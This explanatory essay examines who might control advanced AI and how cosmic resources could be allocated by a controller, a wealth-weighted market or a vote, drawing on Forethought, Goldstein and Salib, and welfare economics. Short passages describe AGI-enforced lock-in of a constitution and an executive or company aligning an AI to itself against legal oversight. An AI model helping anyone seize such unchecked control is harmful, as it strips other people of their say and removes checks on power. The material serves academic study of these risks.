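# Who controls advanced AI and how good the future is: the controllers' values, wealth-weighted markets and democratic control

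## The question and three ways of deciding how resources are used

Advanced AI could one day make resources far beyond Earth available, and someone or something would then decide how to use them. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, according to *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle the arrival of very capable AI. Philosophers, economists and legal scholars disagree about who will decide and how much the quality of the future depends on it.

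Suppose a probe reaches a distant, uninhabited galaxy, where its machines build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. The philosopher William MacAskill describes settlement roughly this way in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Eleven people care about what happens next. Nine want to leave the galaxy wild, and each can pay $1 million for that. The tenth wants to fill it with monuments to himself and can pay $100 million. The eleventh controls the AI that runs the probe, and she wants a library. A vote would keep the galaxy wild, by nine to two. An auction would fill it with monuments, because the first nine people can raise only $9 million between them. If nothing restrains the eleventh person, she will get her library.

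Control over advanced AI here means the practical ability to decide what the most capable AI systems do, regardless of who legally owns them. The controller is the person, group, institution or AI that has this ability. An auction gives a wealth-weighted outcome, in which each person's wishes count in proportion to what they can pay, whereas in a vote each person counts once.

Real arrangements would mix the three. An auction needs a seller whose ownership other people accept, and a vote needs someone to carry out the result, so both depend on some controller's cooperation. No procedure is neutral about power, either. As Forethought points out, a "finders keepers" rule favours whichever groups are strongest when settlement begins, and an auction favours whoever is richest at the time. A more principled procedure could still go wrong, because its principle might be mistaken.

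### Why AI raises the stakes

People without property get a share of what an economy produces mainly through wages. Under full automation, when machines can do all the work that people now do for pay, wages would no longer provide that share. Income would go to the owners of machines, land and energy unless a government redistributed it. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have extended this argument to a future in which patient investors end up owning galaxies.

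*Dos Capital*, a commentary on their argument, lists what must be true for it to work. Machines must substitute for all labour, returns on capital must stay high, governments must redistribute little, and everyone must respect private property claims indefinitely and at any scale. The argument also requires that humanity survives, that humans still hold most of the capital, and that they can still invest sensibly among minds more capable than their own, though these premises usually go unstated.

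Growth of this kind would soon reach Earth's limits. Forethought estimates that the solar system alone could provide about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, enough for one country or company to outgrow all the others without using force. It also estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. These figures are theoretical, and nobody has built such a craft. If they are even roughly right, the question about the galaxy could become practical quite soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress.

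All this would matter less if later generations could undo early choices. In the past they usually have, as empires fell and children rejected their parents' beliefs. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could end this pattern. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) They define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if how it will turn out in the long run is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature may keep changing, but there is a smaller range of ways it could end up.

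Forethought's essay retells the mechanism step by step:

- A ruling power writes a constitution, as complicated as it likes, and trains an AGI to understand it and to have its enforcement as a goal.
- The ruling power gives that AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might govern directly, or the police and the army might consist of machines that obey the constitution and defer to the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
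- It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
- As newer AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check whether they have drifted.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib note that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a single "dominant institution" with "uncontested military and economic dominance" and plenty of AGI. They call this a strong assumption and object that the argument leaves out the politics, because how likely lock-in is depends on what institutions and their rivals do along the way.

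MacAskill has two replies, but neither fully answers the objection. The first is that a government need not start out with permanent control. If it can secure ten years in power, it can use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty more. This still assumes that nobody stops the government during the first ten years. The second reply is that permanent control doesn't require a single ruler. Separate countries could each entrench their own constitution, or bind one another by treaties that AIs enforce. And if a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, its first occupants could keep it permanently.

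Much then depends on whether defence is easier than attack. On Earth, the prospect of later punishment also protects owners, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explains why that protection weakens with distance. If an aggressor conquers an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours may take millions of years to find out.

Even secure ownership of a resource does not necessarily determine how people eventually use it. Goldstein and Salib point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie took enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, because trade and invention moved resources towards those who could do most with them. MacAskill grants that owners of star systems may trade them or give them away, but he expects the final allocation to depend heavily on the first. He estimates, as a personal judgement, that the variance in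 how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

### Owning an AI and controlling it

A share in an AI company is a legal claim, which does not guarantee the shareholder any say over what the company's AI does. In *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), Simon Lermen imagines a chief executive who has aligned an AI to himself, meaning that it reliably does what he intends. Lermen thinks this executive would not step down if the board reminded him of its legal right to remove him. He thinks that right would have no more effect on an AI that obeyed nobody. Property rights, in his account, are entries in government databases, and they hold only as long as some power enforces them.

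One commenter under the essay defends the less dramatic possibility that the later economy grows out of the present one, with money still worth something. This could happen if the checks on AI companies hold until AI is far more capable than people. The companies already train their models on published specifications of how the models should behave, and an executive who wanted to rewrite a specification in his own favour would have to get the change past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government. Another commenter replies that the company as a whole might align its AI to itself at everyone else's expense, without a coup inside the company.

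Guive Assadi argues in *The Case for AI Property Rights* that even the powerful might leave property alone, because once expropriation becomes normal, each of them has to fear being next. How far that protects people who have no power is a separate question. The winner of the galaxy auction gets a deed, but whether the probe builds his monuments depends on the controller.

### Good outcomes and good institutions

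Goldstein and Salib separate the question of what use of the galaxy would be best from the question of what procedure is most likely to find a good use for it. They concentrate on procedure because reasonable people disagree about the best outcome and will probably go on disagreeing. Their model is the industrial revolution. Marx saw real forces, such as downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and projected them forward to a crisis. They argue that he missed how liberal institutions would respond. Property rights and freedom of contract unlocked growth, and democratic governments built welfare states, though nobody could have predicted the details.

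The comparison is imperfect because nineteenth-century workers could put pressure on employers by striking, and full automation would remove that power by ending the need for human labour. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), that liberal values may have spread because societies that held them did better economically. If so, the trend gives little guidance about a world in which human labour has no economic value.

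In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) warns against committing now to any particular vision of an ideal future. He hopes instead for what he calls viatopia, a condition in which society can still steer itself towards very good outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. Goldstein and Salib suspect that viatopia would be less liberal in practice than it sounds. Both sides are therefore arguing largely about institutions. But nobody can judge institutions without some idea of what a good result would be, so they still have to address the question about outcomes.

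### Putting numbers on the value of a future

MacAskill measures futures against the best feasible future, which is the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go for humanity. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least half.

He uses the scale to compare two ways of improving our prospects. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, and that the future will be 10% as good as it could be if we survive. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, a gain of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 90 percentage points of value with 80% probability, a gain of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as large.

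This result depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. MacAskill's own view is close to it, because he and Moorhouse think a mostly-great future is a narrow target that society could easily miss. Someone who thought most surviving futures would be 90% as good as possible would get gains of 18% from removing the risk and 8% from improving the future, and so would prioritize survival.

With this scale, MacAskill also deliberately sets aside whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process. Anyone who thinks it does may consider a wilderness that people voted for better than an identical one that a dictator ordered.

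### Linear preferences and diminishing returns

How much value a division of resources produces depends on how people value additional resources. A person's preferences are linear if doubling their resources always doubles the value they place on them. They show diminishing returns if each additional unit is worth less to that person than the one before.

Suppose Lena and Dan are dividing ten galaxies. Lena's preferences are linear, meaning that each galaxy is worth 10 points to her no matter how many she already has, so all ten are worth 100. For Dan, the first galaxy is worth 90 points, the second 9, the third 0.9, and so on, so all ten are worth just under 100. If Lena gets nine galaxies and Dan gets one, each gets about 90% of the points they would get from having all ten. Now replace Dan with a second person with linear preferences, who wants the galaxies for something Lena considers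 worthless. Every point one of them gains is then a point the other loses, and an even split leaves both at 50.

Lena isn't necessarily more altruistic than Dan. Most self-interested wants do fade quickly as they are met, since a person can eat only so many dinners, whereas someone who wants to help others can always find more people to help. But Forethought's essay warns against relying on this pattern. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for the sake of having them, or want ever more shrines to his own image. People also hold several preferences at once. As they get richer, they satisfy the ones that fade and spend what is left on whichever fades most slowly. On this argument, if anyone deliberately decides how the cosmos is used, most of it would go to satisfying linear or nearly linear preferences, which could be generous, vain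 or fanatical.

### What "good" means

The points so far have measured what people want, but not everyone agrees that this is what matters. According to preference-satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Hedonists hold that only the quality of experience counts. Objective-list theories count some things, such as wisdom, as good for a person even if they don't want or enjoy them. Some people would also include goods that benefit nobody in particular, such as untouched nature.

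Today these views mostly have the same practical implications. Hedonists and preference theorists can both support funding hospitals, for example, because health helps with nearly everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to break down as technology gets better at delivering exactly what counts as good under each theory. A life optimised for pleasure might drift towards undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Even hedonists could disagree with each other about which kinds of mind have the best experiences. Compromise is sometimes possible, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise, but it is not guaranteed.

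The auction and the vote both allocate resources according to people's wishes, so how good they look depends on which theory we choose. If satisfying preferences is what matters, both at least measure the right thing, though the auction gives more weight to the rich. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that money is a poor guide to welfare, because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If happiness or objective goods matter instead, an auction and a vote can each work perfectly and still fill the galaxy with something of little value. A controller could do better than either or far worse, depending on whether their theory is right.

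MacAskill's framework does not require an objective fact about which moral theory is right. Moral realists, who believe in such facts, can speak of the correct view, and MacAskill lets anti-realists substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. But different people may end up with different preferences after such reflection, in which case the same galaxy will count as well used by one person's standard and wasted by another's.

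### Who argues for each answer

Goldstein and Salib argue for markets because prices reveal knowledge no planner has and trade moves resources to those who value them most. They also argue for democratic choice, because it can correct market failures and remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Hardly anyone recommends leaving the decision to whoever controls the AI. But Lermen expects power to override legal title whatever anyone recommends, and Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it.

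## Whether a good future needs people who aim at it

An auction, a vote and a controller's decision each turn somebody's wishes into a use for the galaxy. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the result will probably fall far short of what was possible unless at least some of those wishes are of the right kind. Their argument has three steps:

1. The best futures are a narrow target. Of all the ways things could go if humanity survives, only a few achieve most of the available value.
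2. People rarely hit a narrow target unless they aim at it.
3. So the value of the future depends heavily on what the people who hold resources are aiming at.

Suppose the woman who controls the probe wants a library because she thinks a library is the best use of a galaxy. She is aiming at the good, in the sense meant here, if a good argument for wilderness would change her plans, because she then wants whatever turns out to be best. If she would build the library regardless, she is aiming at libraries and does good only if libraries happen to be good. Philosophers call the first motive *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the *de dicto* motive is common today.

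### How narrow the target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. But this society could miss most of the value within its reach without its citizens noticing. It might own digital minds as people now own software, and give them much worse lives than they could have had. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as nearly every country bans most recreational drugs. Or it might stay around one star when it could have filled billions of galaxies with flourishing lives, and nobody would complain because no citizen would be worse off.

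One mistake can reduce a future's value this much if that value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would increase the product to 0.64.

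They also draw the scores at random. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034. In this model, about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as one at the 99.9th percentile.

That figure depends on the factors being independent, but a society that is wise about digital minds may well be wise about much else. If the five scores always rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would pass the same test. That would still be a small share, but someone who thinks good institutions get many things right at once has reason to be more hopeful than the basic model suggests.

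Whether value keeps growing with resources also matters. If value grows linearly, a perfect civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Settling all of them wouldn't be enough if the best way of using matter produces far more value than almost any other, because most of the galaxies would have to contain that arrangement or something very close to it.

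Other people think that value levels off, so that a common-sense utopia is already most of the way to a ceiling. Whether this makes a mostly great future easy to reach depends on how we add up good and bad things. Suppose we total them separately and set a limit on each total. Suppose also that a civilisation spread over 10²² stars spends one star's worth of resources on causing misery. If one star's worth of good gets more than halfway to the upper limit, one star's worth of misery gets more than halfway to the lower limit, and the future as a whole is no longer mostly great.

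Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit makes the target easy to reach, but it has an odd result. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough happy galaxies, adding one happy solar system would take the future from worthless to mostly great.

Averaging across moral views can make common-sense utopia count as mostly great, but Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of handling moral uncertainty. In one of their illustrations, a person gives equal credence to three views on which common-sense utopia has 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the value of the best feasible future. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. They object that averaging makes the weight of a moral view depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers began to realise, around the 1920s, that the universe was vastly larger than people had supposed, anyone averaging this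 way would have had to cut the unbounded view's influence on everyday decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give that view more weight, which makes a mostly great future a narrow target again.

Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's definitions, a future is less than half as good as the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be a better prospect. So anyone who denies that common-sense utopia is mostly great has to prefer the coin toss to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will find this hard to accept, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it isn't intuitive. They add that a person can think the gamble a better prospect and still think it wrong to impose it on everyone. They conclude that the target is probably narrow, but someone who trusts the intuition more than the theory can reasonably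 reject this step of the argument.

In an online *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse concedes that some ways of resisting the argument are "not totally doomed". For example, a person might need only their own corner of the universe to go well and the rest to avoid atrocities. He also warns against reading "a tiny fraction of the best" as "bleak", since a future that scores near zero on this scale could still be far better than the present.

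### Whether self-interest could be enough

A process can reach a narrow target that nobody is aiming at if some mechanism pushes it there. Evolution, for example, produced wings several times, although no animal was trying to grow them. Self-interest is an obvious candidate for such a mechanism. Hardly anyone has worked to make the whole world richer, yet it is far richer than a few centuries ago, because people who trade and cooperate for their own benefit usually benefit each other as well. Forethought's essay on convergence seriously considers this comparison but rejects it.

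The comparison holds only if what is good for each person adds up to what is good overall. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two views that together might make this true. The first is that the value of the world is the total wellbeing in it. The second is a kind of hedonism on which goodness is a quality we perceive directly in experience, so people who have a good experience tend to recognise it as good. If both are true, selfish people with powerful technology might all arrive at the same excellent experiences, and the world they made could look much like one a benevolent planner would have built.

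Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in both views but advise against confidence in either. Even if both are true, the best experiences may be open only to minds very unlike ours, just as a bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. A purely selfish person has no reason to pay for another mind to enjoy experiences he can't have himself.

Without that pair of views, there are several ways for selfish people to get what they want and still waste most of the future:

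- They improve their own lives but have no reason to create other happy lives unless they gain from doing so.
- They may create poor or even miserable lives when they do gain from it. The owner of a digital servant cares how well it works, which may have little to do with how well it lives.
- They have no reason to protect things that are valuable without being good for anyone, which may include a wild planet that nobody will ever visit.

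How much these cases matter depends on other moral views. Only people who think creating additional happy lives is good will regard the absence of those lives as a loss, and many people don't think it is. The case of the digital servants is harder to dismiss, because nearly everyone agrees that it is bad to create a being whose life is miserable.

People can also fail to pursue their own good. If hedonism is correct, the best available life might involve becoming a device for producing pleasant experiences, which most of us would refuse to do. Money is a poor comparison because its usefulness is obvious, while what ultimately makes a life go well is much less obvious.

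Some good things might still come about as by-products. Whatever people want in the future, they will probably need knowledge and engineering to get it, and either might be valuable in itself. But people produce less of something when they want it only as a means. For example, someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

### Whether extreme wealth would make people generous

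A more hopeful argument is that selfish people will become generous once they run out of things to buy for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse express this as *U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what someone spends on herself, *y* is what she spends on others, and *f*(*x*) rises more and more slowly as *x* grows.

For example, suppose *f*(*x*) is a million times the natural logarithm of *x*, with both amounts in dollars. The next dollar she spends on herself is worth 1,000,000/*x* to her, while the next dollar she gives away is always worth 1. When she has $50,000 to spend, a dollar for herself is worth 20 times as much to her as a dollar for others, so she gives nothing. The two are equal once she spends $1 million on herself, so she gives away every dollar beyond that. With the same preferences and $1 billion, she gives away 99.9%.

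AI could make the people who decide how society runs millions or even billions of times richer than we are. Even a weak wish to do good might then determine how they spend almost all their money. But this depends on generosity being the only want that doesn't fade as people get richer, and vanity and fanaticism may not fade either. Rivalry doesn't fade, because someone who wants a bigger galactic sculpture than his neighbour's won't satisfy that want by getting richer if the neighbour is getting richer too.

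Today's billionaires provide a rough test. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion. A 5% real return on that would bring in $800 billion a year without touching the principal, and billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. The $50 billion is an indirect estimate, based on the roughly $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth, so if they give in proportion to what they own, their share is a little under $50 billion.

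The wealth total comes from the 2025 *Forbes* list, so these figures are already somewhat old, but moderate changes wouldn't affect the result much. If wealth rose to $20 trillion and giving stayed the same, the share would fall to 5%. Giving would have to increase eightfold, to $400 billion, to reach half of the $800 billion.

A more serious problem is what to compare the giving with. Billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that giving makes up 20% to 50% of what billionaires spend. The reinvested money might eventually go to charity, heirs or something else. So the 6% figure shows that great wealth doesn't quickly lead to generosity, but we can't infer much from it about where the wealth will finally go. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat it as weak evidence. They expect people to spend a larger share on altruism in the future than now, but they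 don't expect that share to be most of the total.

Altruists might also come to own more of the world by being patient. Someone who wants to help future people has more reason to save than someone who wants to enjoy life now, and savings grow. But fanatics and people who expect to live for a very long time can be patient too. And if the owners of the cosmos make the main decisions early and those decisions last, patient investors won't have time to overtake everyone else.

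### Whether people would agree after reflection

Even if the rich became generous, they would have to support the right things. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that, even in favourable conditions, most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it.

Present agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after more moral reflection, because they have done so little of it so far. Two walkers who start from the same spot will be close together after ten metres, whichever way each goes, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, defended polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the US government.

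Past moral progress doesn't guarantee a good future either. Much of it happened because the people who were suffering protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens on factory farms, people who don't yet exist, and digital minds designed never to complain can't do that.

AI advisers could remove much disagreement, since many moral disputes are really about facts or rest on mistakes in reasoning. With enough computing power, each person could run simulations in which they reflect for millions of years. But people may not want to follow the results. For example, you might suspect that after ages of reflection you would no longer see any justification for spending more on your partner's birthday present than on a stranger. You would probably buy the present anyway. People may also choose advisers as politicians do, to help them carry out views they already hold.

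What else reflection could achieve depends partly on whether there are objective moral facts. If there are, people who reason well might all discover them. But the truth could be strange and demanding, and people might not act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether believing something is wrong automatically gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it doesn't, everyone could accept the truth without changing how they live, and if it does, people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning the truth.

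Goldstein and Salib reply that such ignorance has drawbacks. If someone retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome arguments, his moral views may die there with him. To spread them, he has to talk to other people, and each conversation might change his mind. They infer that open debate favours moral progress in the long run, provided that it tends to spread true ideas rather than merely catchy ones. Their argument depends heavily on that condition, and they don't show that it holds. They also assume that isolation is a disadvantage, which may not be true for someone who owns a distant galaxy and all the machines he needs.

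If there are no objective moral facts, and each person's standard is what they would want after reflection, nothing would lead different people to the same answer. Even if two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, they still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. The range of possible experiences is enormous, and Forethought's essay argues that common human tastes are far too vague to lead everyone to the same one.

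This matters much less to someone who would count many different futures as good. A person who would be satisfied if her family and friends flourished and nothing terrible happened elsewhere doesn't need strangers to share her values. The case against agreement is a reason to worry about the future only if small moral differences would make it much worse, so it depends on the first step of the argument.

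Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, partly on numerical grounds, against seeking as much power as possible, even for someone convinced that others will never share their values. Suppose you hold a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value, by your standards, that it would have if you held all of it. Increasing your power a hundredfold would raise that to a millionth. If humans, AIs and even aliens would broadly agree after reflection, the future is already likely to contain far more value, and they think a lifetime's work could improve it by more than one part in a million. They would therefore act mainly on the assumption that broad agreement is possible. They place more hope, though, in a minority coming to hold the right view and bargaining with everyone else than in general agreement.

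### Whether markets can work without good motives

In *Can goodness compete?* (2025), a talk about how advanced AI might shape the world over the long term, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values are at a disadvantage when they compete with others. Someone who spends resources on beauty or on preventing suffering has less left for growth than a rival who cares only about growing. In a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, Carlsmith assumes that the future will go well only if "agents optimizing for good values" have a reasonable amount of power, and that goodness must ultimately come from people who are trying to bring it about "or at least caring about good stuff".

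Goldstein and Salib disagree, arguing that markets promote welfare even when the people trading in them are selfish and unethical, because a market's efficiency doesn't depend on anyone's morals. They therefore think a world whose values became fixed early could still be among the best available, as long as the people with those values took part in efficient markets under good democratic government. They acknowledge that the economic theorems behind this claim treat welfare as getting what one wants, and that fixed values would be more worrying if welfare consisted of pleasure, friendship or art.

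Imagine a galaxy whose owner has filled it with digital servants designed to want nothing except to serve her. Even if the market works perfectly, how good this galaxy is depends on what welfare is. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the galaxy is doing very well, because the owner and every servant have exactly what they want. If welfare is pleasure, the answer depends on whether the servants feel anything, and the owner had no reason to make sure that they did. If welfare includes autonomy or friendship, the galaxy could be a disaster.

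Goldstein and Salib therefore need a preference-satisfaction theory, and they need everyone whose welfare counts to have some influence over the outcome, through money or votes. Animals have preferences but can't pay, and people who don't exist can't outbid those who would rather use the resources themselves. Goldstein and Salib say they strongly favour futures where there are far more people than in common-sense utopia and all of them are far richer. But selfish buyers would create those people only if the buyers gained from it, so something other than market efficiency has to explain why those people would exist.

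Carlsmith's assumption fits best with theories on which people can get what they want and still miss what is good. These include objective-list theories, views on which nature matters for its own sake, and most forms of hedonism. An exception is the form of hedonism on which we recognise good experiences by having them, because selfish people might then discover what is good on their own. A preference theorist can also agree with Carlsmith, arguing that many beings with preferences will have neither money nor a vote.

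The two sides may be closer in practice than this suggests. "Caring about good stuff" is a much weaker requirement than aiming at the good whatever it turns out to be. Parents who want their children to be happy meet it, and so do people who buy music because they love it. Markets have always served customers like these, so we can't infer from their past success how they would perform if nobody cared about anything worthwhile. But that success does suggest that ordinary affections can do a lot of good without anyone having the correct moral theory. Whether such affections could bring about a mostly-great future depends again on how narrow the target is.

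Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a great future to sailing to a small island, and they are pessimistic about getting there. One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepts that the target is narrow but suggests improving the ship instead, so that society reliably moves into better waters even if it never finds the island. Goldstein and Salib hold a similar view about institutions. They say that markets and democracy might achieve only 10% of the value that is physically possible and still be the right choice if nothing else would achieve more.

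## What a market outcome maximises and for whom

The two fundamental theorems of welfare economics support Goldstein and Salib's claim that selfish people promote welfare by trading. Both concern Pareto efficient allocations, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off.

According to the first welfare theorem, markets produce a Pareto efficient outcome if they are competitive and complete. In a competitive market, no buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices. Markets are complete if people can trade everything they care about, including cleaner air and goods for delivery in fifty years. The theorem also assumes that everyone always wants a little more of something.

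The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another allocation would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person can't afford what she would get at market prices, or she would already have bought it. What each other person would get must cost at least as much as what they have now, or they could have bought it and had money left for something more. The new allocation would therefore cost more in total than the most valuable output the economy can produce, which is impossible.

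Conversely, under the second theorem, competitive markets can reach any Pareto efficient allocation if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way. The transfers have to be lump-sum, meaning their size doesn't depend on anything people can change, such as how much they work. This theorem also needs stricter assumptions than the first, including that production has no economies of scale. *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* (Hammond, 1997) adds that the same starting wealth can lead to several market outcomes, so the economy may settle on one that nobody intended.

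An efficient outcome can be terrible. Hammond imagines a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps his slaves alive. If no slave can gain without a loss to the dictator or another slave, the arrangement is Pareto efficient. When governments ban narcotics or make children go to school, they reject the theorems' assumption that people's own choices measure what is good for them.

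### How wealth sets the weights

In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), the economist Takashi Negishi proved that the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, where utility measures how well a person's preferences are satisfied. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, which is how much utility an extra dollar would give them. An extra dollar usually gives the rich less utility, so they get larger weights. *Must-Read*, a short note on the result from the think tank Equitable Growth, concludes that the market gives the most weight to the desires of those with the least need.

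The proof shows how ownership determines the weights. A hypothetical planner gives each person some weight and finds the allocation that maximises the weighted sum. That allocation implies a price for every good. At those prices, some people's allotments cost more than they can afford, and other people's cost less. The planner lowers the weights of the first group, raises those of the second and tries again. Negishi proved that for some set of weights everyone's allotment costs exactly what they can afford, and the planner's allocation is then a market equilibrium.

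Suppose the economy consists of 100 units of one resource, of which Ann owns 90 and Bo owns 10. Each has utility ln(own use), so their preferences show diminishing returns. With only one good, they have nothing to trade, and the market outcome is 90 and 10. An extra unit is worth 1/90 to Ann and 1/10 to Bo, which gives her nine times his weight. If *x* is Ann's share, the market outcome maximises

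0.9 ln *x* + 0.1 ln(100 − *x*).

This sum is greatest when 0.9/*x* equals 0.1/(100 − *x*), which happens at *x* = 90. Moving one unit from Ann to Bo would then lower her utility by 0.011 and raise his by 0.095, more than eight times as much. But after weighting, her loss is 0.0101 and his gain is 0.0095, so the weighted sum falls.

An older standard gives everyone equal weight. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians judged an allocation by the plain sum of everyone's utility. In this example, that sum is greatest when Ann and Bo have 50 units each. If Ann were a dictator who cared only about herself, she would take all 100.

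| How they divide the resource | Ann's weight | Bo's weight | Ann's units | Bo's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 | 10 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Ann as dictator | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

All three outcomes are Pareto efficient, as is every other division that uses all 100 units, because neither Ann nor Bo can gain unless the other loses. Efficiency rules out throwing ten units away, but it doesn't determine which division to choose.

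Trade matters once there is more than one good. Suppose there are 100 units of energy and 100 of land, and each person's utility is ln(energy) + ln(land). Ann starts with all the energy and 80 units of land, and Bo has the other 20 units of land. The two goods will have the same price, so Bo will swap 10 units of land for 10 of energy. Ann ends up with 90 of each and Bo with 10 of each. Both are better off, especially Bo, who started with no energy. But Ann still has 90% of the wealth, because trading at market prices removes the waste in the starting allocation without reducing the inequality in wealth.

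The weights match shares of wealth exactly only because utility is logarithmic in this example. If the value of each extra unit fell faster, with utility equal to −1/(own use), Ann's weight would be 81 times Bo's. If both had linear preferences, their weights would be equal, but every division of the 100 units would give the same total, so inequality would not reduce it. What each of them wanted the resource for would matter instead.

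Nobody chooses these weights, and they depend on the scale used for utility. If we multiply Bo's utility by ten, his weight relative to Ann's falls to a tenth of what it was, and the market outcome stays the same. So Negishi's result supports a criticism of markets only if we can compare how much an extra unit matters to Ann and to Bo. Someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless can reject the criticism, but then can't prefer 90 and 10 to 50 and 50 on the grounds that it produces more total welfare.

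### People and minds without purchasing power

A third party, Cy, owns nothing and might be an animal, a person who hasn't been born yet or a digital mind that is someone's property. If Ann and Bo care only about themselves, they still end up with 90 and 10. This outcome is Pareto efficient even if we count Cy's welfare, because anything given to Cy would have to come from Ann or Bo. If all three had the same utility function, equal weights would give each a third.

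Cy gets something only if an owner cares about Cy. If Ann's utility is ln(own use) + (1/9) ln(Cy's use), she will keep 81 units and give Cy 9. If Bo had those preferences and Ann did not, he would keep 9 and give Cy 1. Cy's share therefore depends on how much the owner cares and how rich that owner is. If both owners care, each may rely on the other to give.

Hammond points out that complete markets would require people to trade now for the lifetime needs of their unborn grandchildren and great-grandchildren, in every situation that might arise, which he calls "clearly absurd". In standard models where one generation follows another without end, even a competitive equilibrium may fail to be Pareto efficient.

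Human slavery is a precedent for a market in digital minds. Bergstrom (1971), in *On the Existence and Optimality of Competitive Equilibrium for a Slave Economy*, extended the mathematics of competitive markets to an economy in which some people own others. He started from Conrad and Meyer's finding that slave prices just before the American Civil War roughly equalled the present value of the slaves' labour. Conrad and Meyer took this as evidence that ordinary economic forces were unlikely to end slavery without political intervention. A market in digital minds could work the same way, with buyers paying only for the work a mind could do.

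Goldstein and Salib think that AIs with goals of their own should have legal rights and duties. Their main reason is that an AI with something to gain or lose has an incentive to behave well. The right to own property and make contracts would also give such an AI an income, and therefore some weight in the market, though animals and people who don't exist yet would still have none.

### The positive case for markets

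People know more about their wants and their work than they can put into words. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that this is why no central authority can collect all the knowledge an economy depends on. A cook may be unable to say how much a better oven is worth to her, but she reveals something about it when she decides whether to buy one at a given price. Goldstein and Salib also describe a stronger view, which they trace to Hayek's later work. On this view, the cook may not have valued the oven at any particular amount until she faced the choice, in which case a planner would have had nothing to collect.

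Prices also spread information. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and builders use less of it without needing to know why. The prices of shares, commodities and insurance act as forecasts, and anyone who discovers something that other traders have missed can profit from it. Goldstein and Salib contrast this with the Soviet Union, whose planners struggled to direct labour and capital to their best uses.

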